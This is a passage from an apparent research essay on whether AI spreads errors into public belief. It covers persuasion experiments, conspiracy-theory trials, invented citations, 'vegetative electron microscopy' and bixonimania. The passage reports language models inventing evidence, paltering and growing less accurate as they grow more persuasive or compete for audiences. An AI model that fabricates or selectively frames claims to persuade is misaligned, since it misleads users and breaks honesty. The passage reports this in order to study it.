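| An instruction to use invented information (the largest Llama model) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Instructing the models to use facts also made their claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

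### Twenty-two claims in one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains much of this. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between set-ups. A person may know a reply to one argument for a policy, but few people can answer twenty. People also can't look up each claim while the chatbot is producing more.

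In the most persuasive conversations, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims per conversation. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or about one false claim per conversation. A model that makes many claims probably runs out of well-supported ones and starts to include weaker ones.

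Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more convincing, and once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones helped. This resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter more than his liar, because the models persuaded people by having something to say. A developer could therefore remove the falsehoods without losing much persuasive power. But listeners didn't penalise the falsehoods either, so a developer who measures only persuasion has no reason to remove them.

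These results concern opinions on policy questions, most of which have no correct answer. A participant whose opinion moved 10 points after hearing six false claims had worse reasons for the new opinion, but it may have been no worse than the old one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories give a better test, because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a language model responded to each believer's own theory with specific counterevidence, and belief fell substantially and durably. Many psychologists used to think that evidence was nearly useless against conspiracy theories, since people believe them to satisfy psychological needs. Pennycook concluded that evidence matters much more than the team had thought, as long as it addresses what the person believes. According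 to MIT Sloan, the three researchers also warned that the same technology might talk people into conspiracy theories.

The team's later study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), tested that warning in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, so that belief had room to rise or fall. They then assigned the model at random, with equal odds, to argue for or against the theory. The model was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

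The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and the second used the standard version. In both, arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. The fourth experiment used four leading models of early 2026, and three of them gave these results:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it (%) |
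|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6 |

People accepted truths more readily than falsehoods from Gemini, but accepted falsehoods slightly more readily from Claude and Grok. Claude was at least as convincing as Gemini and Grok, with about half their share of false claims, which fits the finding that making things up adds little to persuasiveness.

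Truth had two other advantages. Arguments against a theory produced more very large changes in belief, such as 40 points or more, even where the average changes were similar. False beliefs could also be corrected. After a pro-conspiracy conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second model that had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but the correction was unusually good, and people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot at home don't get one like it minutes later.

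The comparison between truth and falsehood is slightly imprecise because participants chose the theories, and one common choice, that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, is unresolved. The results also don't cover people who were already sure of a theory or had rejected it.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted a post as public support if it argued for the theory and the participant rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50 out of 100.

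After a conversation that argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though both rises could just about be due to chance, and didn't clearly change with Gemini. The difference remained even among people whose own belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction. One likely reason is that people can damage their reputation by sharing a falsehood, so they hesitate to pass on what they only half believe.

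This matters for the feedback view, because if people pass on corrections more readily than falsehoods, the loop will spread more truth than error. But the participants knew they were discussing conspiracy theories, which are embarrassing to get wrong. Someone who hears from a chatbot that the station is fifteen minutes away has no such reason to hesitate before repeating it in a hotel review.

### An instruction to be accurate

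In the third experiment, the team no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for one raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier effect.

The instruction worked partly because the model didn't really argue for the theory in 15 per cent of the pro-conspiracy conversations. In those conversations it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the effect it had without the instruction. It did this by paltering, as the trained assistant did in the simulated shop. For example, a model can list real gaps in an official inquiry and leave out the reports that later filled them.

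GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved much like this without the instruction. Although it was allowed to lie, it argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to support it. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims in that condition were false, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three developers' standard safeguards didn't stop their models from arguing for the theories and inventing evidence, so this protection depends on what each developer chooses to build.

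Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can delete the line about accuracy, and people who run an open model can train it to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama. A limit that matters more for drift is that telling a model to be truthful doesn't correct mistakes it shares with its training text and its raters. The instruction helps when the model has the right information and would otherwise ignore it.

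### Wrong answers on trick questions

Most people who consult a chatbot just want an answer, and nobody has told the chatbot to change their minds. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied something closer to this, using questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

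In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others. People without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those with one got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it wasn't. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half its answers were wrong.

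At these rates, people filter out few of a chatbot's errors. If 10 of its every 100 answers were wrong, users would adopt about 83 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the share of errors would fall only from 10 per cent to 8.7 per cent.

Even so, the chatbot could easily help people on average. Based on the same scores, it would do so as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the questions. It does harm on the questions it gets wrong, where the share of people with a wrong answer rises from 54 to 69 per cent.

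People can reject more wrong answers if they have a reason to. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and still followed 92 per cent of the right ones. The 8.7 per cent in the example would then fall to about 6.5. Outside a laboratory, however, people seldom find out immediately that an answer was wrong.

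### Giving up "I don't know"

People who don't know something can also decline to answer. Quattrociocchi and Capraro, two of the three researchers behind the term "epistemia", worked with Marcoccia to test whether AI changes this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia et al., 2026), they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these details because online text rarely mentions them, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

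In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the model. In another, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them ask the AI less often, but their accuracy with AI reached only 17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without it. When the advice appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and there was no payment, the share of questions people declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

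Marcoccia and colleagues picked the questions to make the AI fail, so these numbers don't indicate how often it misleads people. More advanced models got most of the films right, though all three models checked failed on the hardest one. The experiments do show how a gap in knowledge can become a false belief. People who take the AI's wrong guess instead of saying "I don't know" add to a shared error.

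### Cues that a fluent error lacks

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz with 1,242 participants in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some two-choice questions and for the wrong one on others. People chose the answer it argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong. The gap could come entirely from what people knew beforehand, because someone who knows the answer counts as following the truthful advice and resisting the false advice. If 71 per cent of people would have been right without help, Claude changed about 17 per cent of the answers in each case, and truth had no advantage. Claude beat human persuaders whom the researchers had paid to succeed, and its lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers.

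Smaller studies suggest why people miss errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 per cent of participants had knowingly encountered an AI hallucination, and more than half of those recognised hallucinations mainly by the poor quality of the text. That sign is absent when a false answer is well written. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

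Expertise gives limited protection. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55 per cent accuracy, or 44 per cent in complex clinical cases. How people work may matter more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted believable errors in an AI's answers and recorded how 77 people used the answers in three realistic tasks. People who caught the errors had usually read the task carefully first and gone through the material in detail, while those who missed them tended to skip that step and copy and paste. Some of those who missed an error accepted it even after hesitating over it.

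### Belief offloading

Accepting an answer for the length of a quiz is not the same as believing it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to define when a person has taken a belief from an AI and not merely used it as a tool. They set three conditions:

- *Uptake.* The AI's answer is part of the reason the person holds the belief, and the person would not have come up with it alone.
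- *Formation.* The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- *Integration.* The belief lasts and guides what the person thinks and does in other situations.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to their partner. If it only improves the wording, it is a tool. But if it adds that the partner has been inconsiderate, the user starts an argument because of this, and months later the user still interprets the partner's behaviour as disrespect, then all three conditions hold. Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with *delegation*, where a person asks an AI to collect the arguments about a policy and then decides for themselves. They also point out that one offloaded belief can produce many others. Someone who lets a chatbot decide which news sources are reliable will then believe what those sources report.

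The paper offers definitions and examples but no experiment. People have long taken beliefs from newspapers and doctors in much the same way. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI composes the belief instead of passing on one that somebody holds, but a newspaper columnist can do that too. They also give a better reason for concern, which is that millions of people use the same few chatbots, so a change to one model could shift all their beliefs in the same direction. A person can also offload a correct belief as easily as a false one.

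Of the three conditions, a rating taken straight after a conversation tests only uptake. The mock posts come closer to testing formation, but few studies have followed people long enough to test integration.

### Effects after a month or two

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. If a conversation moves someone 10 points, about 4 are left a month later. If they had a similar conversation every month and the effects added up, the shift measured right after each conversation would level off at about 17 points. A source that people keep using could therefore maintain a shift indefinitely.

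Evidence about debunking is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points, and worked better than a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model's replies contained less evidence and more questions and calls for caution.

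Two months later there was a second attempt on Trump. People from the debunking group had about half the odds of other participants of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no clear effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

No comparable evidence exists for the conspiracy theories that AI argued *for*, because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct every participant before they left. We therefore don't know whether a false belief from a chatbot lasts as long as a true one.

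### Ordinary questions

The high rates of falsehood in these trials don't carry over to ordinary chatbots, because most of the models tested were instructed to persuade or to give wrong answers. In the UK trial of political knowledge, people learned from ordinary chatbots and even from a sycophantic one.

People probably also fail to notice errors in everyday AI answers, since they missed them whether or not the AI was trying to persuade. In the first film experiment, the model was only answering questions, and it made mistakes without being told to. Glickman and Sharot's accurate and biased algorithms also influenced people equally, although they offered no arguments. Falsehoods can also increase without instructions to deceive, as they did in *Moloch's Bargain* when models competed for a simulated audience. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o is a possible commercial example, because the newer version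 was more persuasive and less accurate. However, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both versions while they were trying to persuade, so the update may have reduced the accuracy of everyday answers less.

People may become more careful with practice. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Claude's influence in the quiz also declined over successive questions as its unreliability became clear. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation also offered some protection. But a general warning doesn't tell people which answers are wrong. If it makes them discount everything a chatbot says, they will reject truths along with falsehoods, and more truths than falsehoods if the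 chatbot is mostly accurate.

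## Whether AI errors enter the public record and get corrected

A wrong answer in a private chat may mislead only one person. If it gets into a scientific paper, a newspaper or an encyclopedia, other people read it, and developers may train later models on it. On the feedback view, such errors accumulate, while optimists expect people to find and remove them. A few errors are documented well enough to trace from origin to correction. People found them, but often years late, and publishers left many copies in place.

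### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in scientific papers, but no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two accidents. Software that digitised two 1950s papers from *Bacteriological Reviews* read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, later used the phrase in English, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

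Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

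The phrase appeared in more papers in the 2020s, perhaps because AI was spreading it or because authors kept making the translation error. A model that completes a badly scanned passage with the phrase has learned it, but the test doesn't measure how often the model would use the phrase when someone asks for help describing an experiment.

In November 2022, about five years after the first Iranian paper, a Russian chemist who had noticed the phrase in a paper on waste water reported it on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published work. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers errors and fraud in science, describes how the publishers responded. Springer Nature retracted the waste-water paper in 2024, after an investigation that also raised concerns about the paper's peer review. MDPI corrected another paper to say "scanning". Elsevier defended a third, saying the phrase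 was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

By April 2025, 22 papers contained the phrase, so publishers had dealt with only a few of them. A developer could try to remove the phrase from an AI model by deleting every document that contains it from the training data, but that would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

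These papers probably led few people to form a false belief, but the case is useful for tracing how an error spreads. Investigators could follow the phrase because it is so odd that a simple search finds nearly every copy. If the same accidents had produced a slightly wrong melting point, nobody could have searched for it this way.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists some of the clues they left that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the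 Starship Enterprise, and the methods section states that the whole paper is made up.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. The chatbots had probably found the first posts about it by searching the web, since the posts were recent and training a new model usually takes longer.

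Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

The error then reached a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, three dermatologists in India published a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". In the study, patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours a day at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases, so a reader could easily have taken the invented condition as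 the explanation for a real correlation. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the paper also led chatbots to treat the condition as better established.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the study in March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Bixonimania* (2024), a preprint by the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, went online on 6 May 2024, and the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026, according to its notice. The press reported on the experiment at about the same time, and several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that describes it as a fake disease, so anyone who looks up the name can find the correction.

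This case differs from most errors in two ways. Nobody had used the word before, so a chatbot searching for it found only the planted texts, whereas a false claim about conjunctivitis would compete with thousands of accurate pages. The person who created the error also knew it was false and wanted people to find out, but nobody is waiting to reveal an error that arises by accident.

### References to papers that don't exist

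A language model asked for sources may invent a paper with a believable title, authors and journal. Invented papers are among the easiest AI errors to count, because a paper either exists or it doesn't.

The largest count of invented references comes from Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who used AI to check about 2.5 million medical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference has risen roughly tenfold since 2023. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gives the total as 4,046 invented references out of 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000.

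The problem is more common in computer science. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references across 53 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses those 100 references. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reported a higher figure for the same conference, partly because it also counted real papers listed with substantially wrong authors.

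| Papers | Share with invented references | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | Retraction Watch |
| Medicine, 2025 | 1 in 458 | Retraction Watch |
| Medicine, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | Retraction Watch |
| Language technology, 2024 | 1 in 362 | Sakai and colleagues |
| Language technology, 2025 | 1 in 39 | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1 in 91 | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
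| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 (two or more, including wrong authors) | about 1 in 20 | Russinovich and colleagues |

Invented references have increased in smaller fields too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Counts like these can be far too high, because invented references are rare and checkers sometimes flag genuine ones. Suppose one reference in a thousand is invented, and a checker catches every invented one but also flags one genuine reference in a hundred. Out of 100,000 references, it will flag 100 invented ones and 999 genuine ones, so about ten in eleven of the flagged references will be genuine. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of the references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. The revised version,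 based on a recheck of the source files, puts the rate at about 0.14 per cent.

The medical audit seems more reliable. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives its precision as 91 per cent, so about nine in ten of the references it flagged were invented. False alarms at that rate could not produce a tenfold increase. The audit may also have missed many invented references, because it couldn't check about 29 million of the 126 million references it collected. Invented references are probably more common among those 29 million, since an invented paper is less likely to have a working identifier.

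AI did not necessarily produce every invented reference. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager that already contains it. An invented paper could also keep spreading this way without further use of AI.

### Who found the invented references

Peer reviewers mostly missed these errors, although three to five of them had reviewed each of the 53 NeurIPS papers. Fortune (2026) reported GPTZero's findings that January, weeks after the conference, and noted that nobody had reported the errors before. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI text, so it had a commercial reason to look. In another case, a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist.

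One language-technology conference caught its 2026 cases before publication. According to ACL's statement, software flagged doubtful references during the final checks, and human experts then confirmed the problems. The organisers rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and the authors had to resubmit them through the normal process.

In court, opposing lawyers can catch AI-invented cases quickly because they have a strong reason to look up any case that hurts their client. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit, the airline's lawyers reported within weeks that they could not find several decisions cited against the airline. ChatGPT had invented them, and in 2023 the judge fined the lawyers who had relied on it. A scientific paper has no opponent with a similar interest in checking its references.

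Invented references are by far the most common of these errors, but they are not the most likely to cause drift, because each one tends to be different and the claims they support can point in any direction. Their main harm is that readers can't trace a claim to its evidence.

The AI ethics researcher Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that a bigger problem is references to real papers that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Nobody can yet detect these on a large scale. If AI tends to suggest studies that support the popular answer, authors who rely on it will all lean the same way, and checking that each reference exists won't reveal the bias. Review articles are a particular worry because many doctors read them instead of the original studies. In the medical audit, the rate of invented references was 57 per cent higher in reviews than in other papers.

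### How much new text AI writes

Counting AI text is a poor way to estimate the number of errors. The 9 per cent estimate for US news articles comes from a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues. Marchal and colleagues cite that study and add that people now use language models to create whole encyclopedias.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles, and one in ten contains an error. It then uses AI for 90 of them, and 15 per cent of those contain errors. The expected number of articles with errors rises from 100 to 104.5. If only 5 per cent of the AI articles contained errors, the total would fall to 95.5. We therefore can't infer from the amount of AI text alone whether errors are rising or falling.

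AI may also let the newspaper publish more articles. If it publishes 500 extra articles at the 15 per cent error rate, 75 more will contain errors, though readers may never open most of them. A count of AI text also leaves out the errors that people pick up from chatbots and repeat in their own words.

### Claims that outgrow the capacity to check them

Even if AI text is as accurate as human text, there could be too much of it to check. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, argues that peer review, courts and similar institutions are reliable partly because they are slow. The delay gives people time to check a claim before it spreads. AI speeds up writing far more than it speeds up checking, and Singh measures the gap between them as

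*R*(*t*) = d*C*/d*t* − d*V*/d*t*

Here *V* is the volume of new material and *C* is the amount that institutions can check. When *R* is negative, volume is growing faster than capacity. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and can thoroughly check 1,000. If submissions grow by 30 per cent a year and checking capacity by 10 per cent, then after five years the journal receives about 3,700 papers and can check about 1,600, or 43 per cent.

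Singh expects the overload to make the checking worse as well. The strain on checkers is

*F* = *L*/(*A* × *Q*)

where *L* is the load of recycled material, *A* is the attention available and *Q* is how well checkers can tell good claims from bad ones. If the load doubles while attention and skill stay the same, the strain doubles. Above some threshold, which differs between fields, checkers start to judge work by its format, fluency and number of citations. Other people then cite what gets through, and developers train models on it, so the next round of text contains more of the same familiar claims.

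This plausibly describes how an overloaded peer reviewer behaves, but Singh analyses no new data and leaves the proposed tests to later work. The formula for *R* also compares rates of growth and leaves out initial spare capacity. If a journal can check 5,000 papers a year and receives 1,000, *R* is negative as soon as submissions begin to grow, but at 30 per cent growth a year the journal would have enough capacity for about six years.

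Sakai and colleagues' count of conference papers gives the argument some support. The number of papers rose by 47 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Had the share with invented references stayed the same, about 29 papers would have contained them in 2025, but 275 did. Growth in volume therefore explains little of the increase in invented references, and authors' growing use of AI probably explains more. Overload may still explain why reviewers let the references through. Sakai and colleagues report that the conferences lowered their requirements for reviewers, who often have to judge unfamiliar topics quickly and face penalties for being late.

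Singh's argument is weakest where software can do the checking. Russinovich and colleagues' tool scanned one whole conference for about four cents a paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS would cost a little over $200. Institutions have fallen behind on invented references, at least, mainly because they didn't check for them.

### AI as a checker

AI can also help to check claims that are harder to verify than a reference. The AI fact-checker in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. On X, a feature called Community Notes displays a user's correction under a post if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In 2025, X began to let AI programs draft these notes. People still decide which ones appear, so the system uses AI's speed without requiring anyone to trust its verdict.

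The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches 130 million scientific articles every week for signs of fraud and careless writing, including "vegetative electron microscopy". Its website lists organisations that use it on drafts as well as published articles. One of its detectors uses a list of more than 8,000 suspicious phrases. This works well for known errors, but a person has to spot each new one first, as the Russian chemist did.

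AI checkers have weaknesses too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that most of the models they tested accepted rumours too readily, though the tests were designed to mislead the models. A checker may also have learned the same mistake as the writer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come from different companies, but both had learned "vegetative electron microscopy", so neither would have reliably caught the phrase in the other's work. Checking against an outside database avoids this problem, which may be why AI has been most successful at checking references.

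Wikipedia editors must support what they write with reliable published work, and anyone can remove a claim that lacks it. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have also been able to delete an article immediately if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to works that don't exist. These rules should stop many invented references, but they are less reliable against an error that has already appeared in a journal, as bixonimania had by November 2024.

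### What happens after someone finds an error

When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers it flagged for invented references. This was partly because some of the papers were only weeks old, and many publishers may not have known about the problem until the audit. But the sample went back to 2023, so other papers had gone uncorrected for years.

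Editors disagree about what to do with such papers. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, argue that a paper with an invented reference should be retracted because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the invented references, such as one in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fake. About 91 per cent of the flagged papers had only one or two such references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes that need only a correction.

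A strict rule would give authors a stronger reason to check their work, but it would also remove sound research over an error in a minor reference. Correcting errors quickly probably does more to prevent drift than a strict rule does. If a correction takes two years, people can cite the error and developers can train models on it in the meantime.

Corrections can contain errors too. The publisher Sage wrongly blamed a large language model when it retracted a paper full of "tortured phrases", the strange synonyms that appear when software rewords a text to hide plagiarism. The paper came out months before ChatGPT, and Cabanac reproduced its phrases with Spinbot, an older rewording program. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases* reports that Sage has since corrected the notice. Blaming AI for errors that people made by other means makes AI's effect on the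 record look larger than it is.

Better models will produce fewer new errors, but they won't remove the old ones. Topaz and colleagues therefore want publishers to check references before peer review and in papers they have already published. They also want databases to attach warnings to flagged papers. This would help because uncorrected copies often remain in circulation after a journal posts a correction on its own website.

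### Refutable claims, records of origin and knowledge sanctuaries

Marchal and colleagues propose broader protections for a time when AI agents produce and organise much of what people know. They want developers to show that an agent is competent, behaves with intellectual honesty, and is falsifiable, meaning that others can test its claims and prove them wrong. Technical systems would record the provenance of information, or where it came from. Society would also maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected bodies of knowledge that people have vetted, so that human understanding doesn't depend entirely on AI.

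Falsifiability is useful only if somebody tries to refute the claim. Invented references are among the easiest claims to refute, since anyone can search for the title, yet thousands got into print. An agent that states its sources and reasoning makes checking easier, but somebody still has to be responsible for checking, as the ACL organisers were.

Records of origin would have helped more with bixonimania. The dermatologists' paper cited its source, and a reader who followed the reference would have found a statement in the preprint that it was made up. Patients could have checked in the same way if the chatbot had shown where its answer came from. But few readers follow such links, and the record is lost when someone repeats a claim from memory. Text that traces back to a good source can also be wrong. "Vegetative electron microscopy" led back to genuine papers in a respectable journal,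 but a scanning error had created the phrase.

Knowledge sanctuaries would give people and developers a reliable body of material to compare AI output with, but deciding what to admit would be difficult. Peer review alone is not a strict enough test, because it passed the dermatologists' sentence about bixonimania and the 53 NeurIPS papers. Stricter vetting takes expert time, which is already scarce, so a sanctuary would have to be small or slow to update. It could also preserve experts' mistakes, such as the old explanation of stomach ulcers, and give readers more reason than usual to believe them.

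## What evidence would show drift across a population

Finding an AI error in a journal or a chatbot's answer doesn't show that a population came to believe it. To show that AI has caused epistemic drift, researchers would have to establish four things:

1. *Movement.* The share of people who hold a belief changed.
2. *Error.* The change took the population further from the ground truth.
3. *Direction.* People moved towards the same mistake that AI systems make.
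4. *Cause.* They would not have moved as far without AI.

Suppose 60 per cent of hotel guests now think the walk to the station takes fifteen minutes, up from 40 per cent last year. Timing the walk can confirm that more guests are now wrong. If the receptionist has been telling people "ten minutes", the guests must have picked up "fifteen" somewhere else. Even if the receptionist says "fifteen", the guests may have got it from a new tourist map that gives the same figure.

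No known study establishes all four for AI, though several establish one or two.

### Trust, AI text and vocabulary

Falling trust in the news can be mistaken for drift. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, describes an experiment that alerted readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to the problem of AI fakes. Afterwards, the readers trusted news slightly less, including news from the newspaper itself. But their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 per cent immediately afterwards, and five months later fewer of its subscribers had cancelled. People who trust news less but read more of a careful newspaper may well form more accurate beliefs.

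A rise in AI-written text doesn't establish drift, because the text may be accurate or nobody may read it. People can also start using the same words without believing the same things. To detect drift, researchers have to ask people questions that have right answers and score their responses.

### Questions the model gets wrong

The clearest sign would come from two sets of questions, one that a widely used model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. These invented figures compare people's answers before the model's release with their answers two years later:

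| How often people use the model | Questions it gets wrong: share giving the model's answer (%) | Questions it gets right: share giving the model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 → 31 | 60 → 61 |
| Sometimes | 30 → 33 | 60 → 64 |
| Often | 30 → 37 | 60 → 69 |

People who learn from the model should improve on questions it gets right and get worse on questions it gets wrong. Few other explanations fit this pattern. If heavy users were just careless, they would get worse on both sets of questions, and if they were keen readers, they would improve on both. Their wrong answers should also match the model's. If the model wrongly puts a country's unemployment rate at 8 per cent and heavy users increasingly put it at 3 per cent, they learned that figure elsewhere.

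Results like these would establish drift on the questions the model gets wrong, even if it had made people better informed overall.

Other results would count against drift. Heavy users might move no further towards the model's errors than people who never use it. They might improve on both sets of questions, which would suggest that they check what it tells them. Or the shift might have begun years before the model's release, as the decline in the language of evidence in Congress did. A finding of no shift is convincing only if the study was large enough that it would probably have detected one.

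The test is weakest for errors that the model learned from the public. If 80 per cent of people already believe something false, a model that repeats it can mislead few others, but it may still stop believers from changing their minds. Researchers would then need to look for a false belief that fades among non-users but lasts among users, as the feedback view predicts.

### How many people and how many questions

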